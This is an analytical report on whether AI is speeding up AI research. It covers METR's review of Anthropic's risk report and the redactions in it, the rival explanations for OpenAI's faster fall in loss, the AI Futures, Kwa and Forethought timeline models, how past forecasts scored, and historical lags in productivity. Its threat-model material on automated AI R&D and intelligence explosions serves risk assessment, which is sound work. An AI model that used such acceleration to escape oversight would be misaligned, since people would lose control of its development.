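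Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. Its public risk report in August said that research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether the true factor was above or below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

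### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

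Readers can therefore examine the AECI result but not the reasons for the 80%. Those reasons matter more for a forecast, because an acceleration caused by AI may lead to further acceleration, while one caused by a backlog of good ideas will end when the backlog is used up. Even the full record might not have settled the matter. METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them.

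Lorica points out that METR also could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

METR and Anthropic both have mixed incentives. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Associated Press) that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a fast pace could attract investors as well as regulators. METR disclosed that a team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised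 redactions.

### The fall in pretraining loss

Two weeks later, OpenAI's loss figures gave outsiders another data series. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a line with one bend to the 13 models, leaving out a further internal model, and placed the bend in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten.

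Much of the ratio comes from how slowly loss fell before 2026. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 in March 2023. The best models of late 2026 were below 0.8, and extrapolating back at 0.156 a year gives a loss of about 0.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's pretraining had therefore hardly improved on this measure for nearly three years. If loss had been falling by 0.078 a year over that period, the recent rate would be double the earlier one. The average fall from GPT-3.5 to late 2026 was roughly 0.05 a year, about a third of the recent rate.

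Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but METR finds the change less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies measure loss on different text, so their losses aren't directly comparable. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability scores, including the ECI, while loss barely changed.

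### Why a factor of 2 and a factor of 7 can both be right

| Measure | Models | Break | Rate before | Rate after | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Leading models | 2024 | about 1.7 doublings a year | about 3.3 doublings a year | about 1.9 |
| AECI | Anthropic | October 2025 | about 15 points a year | about 29 points a year | 1.9 |
| Pretraining loss | OpenAI | February 2026 | 0.022 a year | 0.156 a year | 7.1 |

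The factors of 1.9 and 7.1 describe different companies, with breaks four months apart. They would probably differ even within one company, because pretraining is only one source of a model's ability. For example, a developer's score might rise by 15 points a year, with 2 points from better pretraining and 13 from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. If pretraining then contributed seven times as much and the rest stayed the same, the score would rise by 27 points a year (14 + 13), or 1.8 times the old rate.

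In this example, a sevenfold change in pretraining produces a visible break in the scores. According to Techkoll, METR found no break in the real scores in early 2026, either on the ECI or on METR's own combined score, the METR Capability Index (MCI). For the example to match, the contribution from everything other than pretraining would have to shrink from 13 points to about 1, or a given fall in loss would have to raise the score by far fewer points than assumed.

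On 5 December three METR researchers proposed an explanation based on how well models use output tokens, which include their written reasoning. A model that uses a long chain of reasoning better can score higher on benchmarks than another model with the same pretraining loss. METR thinks OpenAI's models have varied in how much of their ability comes from pretraining and how much from using output tokens well. The ECI and the MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so they would reflect both sources of ability, whereas the loss series reflects only pretraining.

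This fits Kaplan's account of reinforcement learning, and it would explain why OpenAI's scores rose quickly from 2024 while its loss did not change. But METR proposed the explanation after seeing the mismatch, and published it as a research note, which gets less review than its reports. One test would be to give all of OpenAI's models the same low limit on output tokens. If METR is right, the trend in scores under that limit should bend in early 2026, as the trend in loss did.

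### Causes other than AI research labour

OpenAI's loss could have fallen suddenly because delayed work arrived all at once. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) calls this the null hypothesis. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and once it solved the problems, it could also use the computing power it had accumulated. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. gw estimates that five to six months separate Spud from Astra 6.2 (released as GPT-6.2 Astra). Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was time for a few progressively larger runs.

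The dates fit this explanation, and so does the flat stretch before 2026. If it is right, the steep fall is temporary, and the rate should drop back towards the longer average of roughly 0.05 a year once OpenAI has used up the backlog. AI labour could still have contributed, for example by fixing the pretraining problems sooner. But a forecaster who extends the rate of 0.156 through 2027 assumes that the backlog was not the main cause.

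The leading alternative explanation for Anthropic's speedup is reinforcement learning. After METR's assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 break in the ECI was mainly a break in OpenAI's results. Anthropic's models showed no similar break until late 2025, when their growth rate also roughly doubled. That break is visible in public ECI scores, without any internal models. Each company sped up once; the leading scores across all companies did not speed up twice, to four times the original rate.

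Nobody attributed OpenAI's break to coding agents, which were still poor in 2024. If Anthropic expanded reinforcement learning for reasoning a year or so after OpenAI did, that would explain both breaks. It would also help explain why METR's factor drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, since those models' growth had already risen during the earlier period.

Gains of this kind may not last. A developer that uses 1% of its training budget for reinforcement learning can expand it 50-fold without buying more chips. Once reinforcement learning takes half the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted that growth in the time horizon would slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR reported no break on either capability index in early 2026, which suggests the slowdown had not yet begun.

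Reinforcement learning doesn't explain everything that happened in 2026. If Kaplan is right that it hardly affects loss, it cannot be why loss began to fall faster at OpenAI and, less clearly, at Anthropic. Something else, such as larger models, better methods, delayed projects or AI labour, must also have improved pretraining.

Outsiders can't easily rule out a jump in computing power. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not grow faster than before, but a company can put an unusually large share of its compute into one model even if the total grows steadily. Todd inferred from Mythos's price that it may be such a case. That would produce a jump like the one dprkay drew.

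Benchmark saturation, when models get nearly everything right, is a less likely cause of a false acceleration. It usually hides progress, because a model that scores 95% has little room to show improvement. Bot Mutiny reports that METR lists the growing saturation of Anthropic's benchmarks among its concerns. As more benchmarks saturate, the score depends on the few hard ones that remain, and a company that trains specifically for those can seem to improve faster than it does.

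These explanations lead to different forecasts for 2027. If reinforcement learning caused the break in Anthropic's trend, the AECI should keep rising by about 29 points a year and later flatten. If AI labour caused it, and each better model adds more labour than the last, growth should rise above 29 points a year unless ideas become harder to find just as quickly. A year of data after the break is too little to distinguish a straight line from a gentle upward curve. Anthropic could help by publishing each model's scores before and after reinforcement learning, since an acceleration that appears only in the later scores would support nostalgebraist's account.

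## Models that put a date and a size on the acceleration, and how forecasts have scored

METR's finding that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before covers one company over one year. Forecasting when AI will take over research, and how fast progress will be afterwards, requires a model in which better AI contributes to the research behind the next AI. One of the most detailed is the AI Futures Model, by the AI Futures Project. It has 33 parameters, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), in which Thomas Kwa proposes a version with eight.

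### The AI Futures Model, step by step

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the December 2025 version of a model that follows a leading AI company through three main milestones. The first is an automated coder, which can do all of the company's coding. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best human researcher's "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The third is artificial superintelligence, which is far better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task.

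The model's inputs are the company's computing power and its human staff, both of which grow more slowly in later years. The model uses these to project effective compute, which it links to METR's time horizon. The forecaster chooses the horizon at which AI could replace every human coder, and the automated coder arrives when effective compute reaches the level linked to that horizon.

Before then, AI does part of the coding. The share of coding tasks it can do follows an S-shaped curve that levels off slightly above 100%, so AI eventually masters all of them. Extra coding labour lets the company carry out more experiments, but experiments also need chips. Kwa reports a setting that corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87 between labour and computing power. The elasticity between coding tasks is only about 0.33, so the tasks AI can't yet do considerably limit the gains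 from automating the others.

Better research taste then raises the value of each experiment. As software improves, effective compute rises, and the next round starts with better coding and taste. Once AI does all the research, chips limit the number of experiments, so more coding helps less and less, and the pace depends mainly on taste. If taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. With the median parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, taste alone isn't enough to shorten the doublings, and each takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations.

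Many simulations with randomly drawn parameters produce a range of dates. In December 2025 the median date for the automated coder was late 2030 with Lifland's parameters and 2029 with those of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project. Lifland then adjusted his median by hand to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data, and Kokotajlo adjusted his to 2030. Lifland's 10th and 90th percentiles were 2027 and 2085.

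| Part of the model | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Growth of the time horizon so far | METR's measurements |
| Growth of computing power and staff | Past growth, with a slowdown the forecasters expect |
| How quickly AI's research taste improves | How quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures |
| Time horizon needed to replace all coders | Judgement |
| Whether later doublings of the horizon come faster | Judgement, partly from theory |
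| Adjustments to the final dates | Judgement |

Kokotajlo was unsure whether AI would need an 80% horizon of one month or 100 years to replace all coders. Those values are about ten doublings apart, which would take more than three years even at one doubling every four months.

Corrections to the structure of the project's earlier model changed its forecast more than any new evidence did. The April 2025 model behind *AI 2027* gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to the automated coder, and the new one gave December 2031. About two of those five years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before full automation. In the old model, a permanent doubling of research speed made software improve twice as fast forever, because the model left out the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Including computing power for experiments in the new model added about another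 year.

### How far one assumption moves the date

The forecast date depends heavily on whether later doublings of the time horizon take less time than earlier ones. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If every doubling takes that long, ten of them take five years. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, ten take 39 months, and infinitely many would fit into five years. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was 2029 with doublings that speed up, and 2034 with a constant doubling time and everything else unchanged. A constant doubling time of four months gave 2030. Kwa found that changing the parameter for this speedup could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

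Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) therefore added two other ways to set the date. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the three forecasters prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, or how many times faster coders work with AI. They explain the second with a simple model that tracks uplift minus 1, the speed that AI adds. Kokotajlo assumed that coders were twice as fast with AI, that the added speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The added speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table starts from mid-August 2026 and changes one assumption at a time.

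| Assumption changed | Date of the automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Added part doubles every 2 months | around the start of May 2027 |
| Added part doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.2 instead of 2 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift is 1.04 | spring 2030 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 instead of 20 | September 2028 |

The two shorter doubling times come from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The 3.5-month figure allows for Mythos having arrived ahead of the long-term trend. The two lower values for current uplift roughly match METR's second developer trial, which probably underestimated the gain. Raising the final target to 32 adds less than four months, so this model's forecast depends more on how much AI helps today and how quickly that help is growing than on exactly what full automation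 requires.

Uplift, revenue and the time horizon all gave nearly the same date, but this agreement is weak evidence that the date is right. Kokotajlo, who was struck by the agreement, had guessed the inputs for all three methods. The update acknowledges that its authors may have leaned towards their existing views, and that Lifland looked at the simple model's results before choosing the uplift inputs.

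### AI 2027's multipliers

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the research supplement to *AI 2027*, assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and forecasts what follows. For each milestone, it estimates a progress multiplier, which is how much faster software improves with AI than with people alone. It also estimates how long people alone would take to reach the next milestone with a fixed supply of chips.

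| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Median time to the next milestone with people alone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

The dates come from dividing the time humans would need by the multiplier. At 25 times the human pace, 19 years of work takes about nine months, and at 250 times it takes less than one month. Because the multiplier rises from 25 to 250 during the work, the simulation gives four months.

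The first multiplier assumes that coding becomes about 100 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, a fivefold gain in research overall would then require coding to be about 80% of the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead add up the gains from several ways researchers could reorganise their work around nearly unlimited coding labour. The later multipliers depend more on surveys of researchers and on intuition, and the uncertainty becomes very large. For the last step, the 80% interval for how long the work would take humans runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

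### Kwa's eight parameters

Kwa's METR model leaves out the time horizon and doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill. Its central formula is:

research output = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ

Here L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, and C is computing power. The exponents α and ζ measure how strongly output responds to labour and to computing power. People do only the tasks that AI can't, so each remaining task gets twice as many people when AI has automated half of all tasks, and 100 times as many when it has automated 99%. Research output improves the software, though improvements get harder to find. As effective compute grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve that never quite reaches 100%.

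The note gives both mid-2032 and late 2032 as the median date for 99% automation. Kwa built and wrote up the model in about 15 hours, and describes the parameter values as educated guesses based on other models and on asking around. Kwa also considers it impractical to test the model on older data, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

The date depends most on how much effective compute it takes to automate more of the work. In Kwa's model, moving from 50% to 73% automation takes e^(1/v) times as much effective compute. With 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, that is between 4.5 and 67 times as much. These values give very different dates in a rough calculation where AI had automated a third of research in January 2026 and effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, the product of Kwa's starting rates for software and chips. AI would reach 99% automation in early 2029 if 1/v is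 1.5, in late 2031 if it is 2.8, and in the second half of 2034 if it is 4.2. The middle date is close to Kwa's median even though the calculation includes no feedback, which suggests that in the full model faster research roughly offsets harder ideas and slower growth in chips.

Research output in Kwa's formula depends mostly on computing power. With α at about 0.21, near the middle of the range, 99% automation makes research only 2.6 times as fast as it would be with people alone. *AI 2027* assumes a multiplier of 5 from automated coding and 25 from a superhuman researcher. Kwa still projects research output will rise 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, but much of that increase comes from more chips.

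### Forethought's estimate of the size

Forethought's model, described in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), starts on the day an AI company can replace every human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. It gives no calendar date for that day. The model holds computing power fixed and lets software improve itself. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would then happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

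Three parameters drive the result, and Davidson and Houlden chose a range for each:

| Parameter | Range | How they estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32, median 8 | Surveys of researchers, a list of possible gains, a simple model of labour and chips |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | Past growth of research effort and software efficiency, then adjustments |
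| Room left for improvement | 6 to 16 factors of ten | Comparison with how efficiently people learn, and a good deal of guesswork |

A year of progress here means the progress made in a year at the recent pace, when software and computing power each supplied half the gains. If computing power stays fixed, software must improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of progress in one year, and 20 times as fast to produce ten.

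The first parameter, the initial speed-up, nearly reproduces both headline figures on its own. Davidson and Houlden spread its probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2 to 32, which gives a 60% chance of an initial speed-up above 6 and a 17% chance of one above 20. Over a single year, the cases where progress speeds up further seem roughly to offset those where it slows down. The feedback matters more over shorter periods. Davidson and Houlden give about a 40% chance of three years of progress within four months. That would require an 18-fold speed-up, but the initial speed-up has only about a 21% chance of exceeding 18.

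The 60% therefore depends mainly on surveys and judgement about a situation nobody has observed, and less on the historical estimates of r. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. They estimate, very roughly, that the model gives a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast in *AI 2027*.

None of these forecasts is fully independent of the others. Kwa simplified the AI Futures Model, and the AI Futures Project and Forethought draw on many of the same surveys and growth equations.

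### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved much earlier during 2026. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher was 2031. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that one would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

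The main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, which implied that AI was multiplying the company's pace by about 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. Lifland and colleagues then tried several other methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
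| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7-fold gain in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date, and it relies on simulations that were very unlikely under the model. In those runs, AI typically had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. When Lifland and colleagues also required a gain of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the runs they had kept. If the model failed to predict 1.7 because its structure is wrong, selecting the few runs that reached 1.7 won't correct the structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for the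 cause of the miss but reached no firm conclusion.

Kwa's model has the same difficulty. Even with α at its highest value, 0.35, AI would need to automate about 78% of research tasks to make research 1.7 times as fast, but Kwa's range for January 2026 was 25% to 50%. Either automation has advanced very quickly, or labour matters more than Kwa assumed, or 1.7 is too high.

The third possibility is plausible. METR says the total acceleration could plausibly be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. If AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, the pace without AI would be 1.06 times the old one in the low case and 1.4 times in the high case. AI would then have multiplied the pace by about 1.2 (1.3 ÷ 1.06) or 2.1 (3 ÷ 1.4). The revision needed would be much smaller if the lower figure is right.

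Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, initially endorsed METR's findings but later became less comfortable with what forecasters inferred from them. METR ruled out faster growth of training compute as a major cause, but Tadepalli thinks computing power for experiments probably contributed. Tadepalli also objects that going from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything may require data from fields where results are slow or hard to judge, and that Anthropic's pace is not evidence about that step.

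### Forecasts that ran too fast

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded *AI 2027*, a scenario they co-wrote. They found that by the end of 2025 its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%, and in August 2026 to between 70% and 90%. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%.

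The results behind the average varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But the blog Second Thoughts points out that uplift, the measure closest to how much AI speeds up research, was only 17% of what the scenario implied. Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute this mainly to having overestimated uplift at the start. The score for the time horizon depends on which curve is used, because the original chart contained an error. Progress was 4% faster than a corrected curve but a third slower than the published one.

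The scenario was also faster than its authors expected. Kokotajlo wrote, in a post quoted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, that the group's forecasts were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario. Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030.

Company leaders also predicted faster progress than occurred. In March 2025, Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months. In late 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt judged in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that this had not happened. Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code in July 2026, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026). Anthropic also expected AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt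 gave that about a 6% chance and proposed judging the forecast in mid-2027.

### Forecasts that ran too slow

Most forecasts for 2026 have underestimated progress. In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Within weeks, she replaced it with a guess of more than 100 hours, as Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) explains. By then, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

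The choice of doubling time would have changed the forecast more than moving from one end of Cotra's range to the other. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours in November 2025, a doubling time of seven months gives 18 hours by the end of 2026, and one of four months gives 48 hours. Nobody can score these forecasts precisely, because METR's measurements became unreliable above 16 hours.

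Greenblatt's forecasts were also too cautious. The trend implied a 16-hour horizon by the end of 2026, and models were at or near that level by the middle of the year. Greenblatt expected AI to make engineers at AI companies about 1.75 times as productive by December. Kwa's estimate for Anthropic's researchers in July was already about 2.5 times, though it covers more than engineering and is disputed.

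Greenblatt also wrote that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. If that relationship is a power law, making them 1.75 times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.14. To reach METR's factor of 1.7, engineers would have to be ten times as fast, AI would have to help greatly with other work, or engineers' speed would have to matter more than Greenblatt thought. A few months earlier, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt had lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI research before 2028 because 2025 had brought no unusually fast progress.

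The 2025 pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether growth in effective compute would triple for two years. The forecasts can't be scored yet because the last two-year period they cover begins around the start of 2027. METR's factor of 2 for Anthropic doesn't answer the question because it uses a different measure and a later baseline. When respondents were asked to assume that AI outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' stayed at about 20%, so the two groups disagreed more about whether such AI would exist than about what it would do.

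### Extrapolation against judgement and models

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and readers would have done well to assume that what they expected in six months would take six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025, which extended existing trends, also underestimated progress.

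Extrapolating the long-run trend worked best in 2025. Wiblin notes that GPT-5 was on the existing trend when it came out that August, although the public saw it as a failure and many experts then pushed their forecasts later. Forecasters who had expected faster progress on benchmarks were also wrong. In one survey, respondents predicted a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual top score was 81%. In 2026 progress was faster than the long-run trend, and extrapolating from 2024 onwards gave better forecasts.

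Extrapolating from a very short record can give absurd results. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project calculated that if the leading AI company's revenue, then about $20 billion a year, kept growing about fourfold annually, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. By mid-2026, Wiblin had extrapolated from less than six months of Anthropic's revenue that it would equal the world economy in early 2028. Forecasters have to judge which period to extrapolate from, so disagreements over whether to rely on extrapolation or judgement are partly about which years count.

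Detailed models have not yet been shown to forecast better than a well-chosen trend line. The AI Futures Model's clearest test so far was the pace of progress in November 2026, and it gave less than a 4% chance to the outcome METR estimated. Its predecessor predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. However, the models make it possible to find errors that a forecast from intuition would have hidden, such as failing to allow for ideas getting harder to find.

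This evidence covers less than two years and is mostly about forecasts of how capable AI would be. The errors are also correlated, since one year of unexpectedly fast progress makes every cautious forecaster wrong at once. Over longer periods, forecasts have erred in both directions. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and predicted human-level AI by 2010, but in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Cotra's more elaborate comparison in 2020 had a median of 2050, which looks late to most forecasters who have revised their dates this year.

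Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the best-known AI forecasters earned their reputation by trusting straight lines on logarithmic charts to continue, and that they have a worse record on politics and economics. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that China would merge its leading AI projects by mid-2026, but its authors found no sign of that. Politics will also make the November forecasts harder to score, because they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher and companies or governments have imposed even a partial slowdown, forecasters will have to estimate what would have happened without it.

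## Why productivity gains from earlier technologies appeared late

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Kwa forecast when AI will reach a given level of ability, but the rest of the economy may not benefit until much later. Steam, electricity and computers were general-purpose technologies, meaning many industries used them, they kept improving, and they prompted further inventions. People used each for decades before it noticeably raised national productivity.

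### How statisticians measure productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital combined. Economists calculate its growth as what remains after they subtract the contributions of both inputs:

TFP growth = growth of output − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labour's share of income × growth of hours)

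Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and hours worked by 1%, and capital earns 40% of income. Total factor productivity (TFP) then grows by 0.8% (3 − 1.6 − 0.6). Labour productivity grows by about 2%, of which 1.2 points come from workers having more equipment.

Because TFP is a remainder, any errors in the other figures affect it. Statisticians count what firms sell, adjusted for inflation, and what they invest in buildings, machines, software and research. They generally don't count time spent training staff or redesigning procedures as investment, even if the firm benefits for years. They also miss some improvements in service, such as booking a flight by telephone at any hour.

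### Electric motors and the factories of the 1920s

In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared the slow payoff from computers with the earlier slow payoff from electric power. His *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) restates the argument with more data. Edison introduced central power stations in 1881, but at the end of that decade electric motors still supplied less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share was about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) puts it at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

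In a steam-powered factory, a large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces how individual motors replaced this system between 1880 and 1930. At first, many manufacturers used each electric motor to turn a section of shaft that drove a group of machines. This saved some energy but left the factory much as it was. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, owners could build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them. They could also change one part of the factory without stopping the rest.

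Few owners would demolish a sound factory to get these gains. Power from utilities also remained fairly expensive until about 1914 to 1917. In the 1920s, cheaper power coincided with heavy investment in new plants. Manufacturing TFP, which had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, so the causes were probably common to all of manufacturing. Industries that electrified more tended to get more output from their capital.

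David and Wright attribute the 1920s surge in productivity across industries to both electrification and a change in the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress then restricted it. Relative to prices, industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively, and workers changed jobs less often. The delay of about forty years therefore depended partly on a war and on immigration policy, so a forecaster can't treat it as a fixed property of general-purpose technologies.

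### Computers and the rise after 1995

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." According to David, economists responded that statisticians were missing the gains, that enthusiasts had oversold computers, or that the gains required a long and costly transition. David favours the third explanation. Computers provided 0.56% of the services that American firms got from their equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990. By that measure, computerisation in the late 1980s had gone about as far as factory electrification had around 1900.

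American labour productivity grew faster after 1995. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) uses estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel to show how much information and communications technology contributed.

| Percentage points a year | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More ICT equipment and software per hour worked | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| TFP growth in producing ICT | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
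| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

ICT accounts for the whole acceleration and for half of productivity growth in 1974–90, the period in which Solow made the remark. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) therefore argues that the real puzzle is why people expected so much so soon.

The table gives less support to the idea that firms were finally reorganising around computers. Much of the rise came from producing better and cheaper ICT, and TFP growth in the rest of the economy fell from 0.61 points in 1991–95 to 0.47 in 1996–2001. The method also assumes that ICT earned an ordinary return. It can't show how fast productivity would have grown without computers, because firms would have invested the money in something else.

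David offers reasons why personal computers changed the organisation of work so little. In the 1980s they replaced machines built for particular tasks, such as dedicated word processors. They were more flexible, but each office had to adapt them to its own work. They also created new tasks, such as preparing slides and typeset reports. Employees could produce better-looking documents, but companies often left the surrounding procedures unchanged.

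The faster growth did not last. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022) reports that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries. In Australia, labour productivity grew by 2.2% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.2% a year from 2005 to 2021. A forecaster in 2001 who assumed the faster American growth would last would probably have been much too optimistic.

### Steam took longer still

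James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, but steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until about 1830. Crafts estimated steam's contribution to the growth of British labour productivity, counting railways as well as the engines in factories and mines.

| Period | Stationary engines (points a year) | Railways (points a year) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | | 0.01 |
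| 1800–30 | 0.02 | | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Early steam engines were too expensive to run for many uses. In a Lancashire textile mill, a unit of steam power cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, £13 in 1850 and £8 in 1870. Much of the later fall came from high-pressure engines, which burned far less coal but required better boilers. Steam's gains were therefore delayed because the engines available in 1800 were not good enough, whereas electric motors worked well by the 1910s but manufacturers lacked suitable factories.

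Crafts puts the delay in productivity gains at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), dates steam's peak effect to about a hundred years after Watt's invention. But the first major railway opened in 1830, and railways added 0.16 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next two decades. Most of the delay disappears if it is measured from the first major railway instead of Watt's engine.

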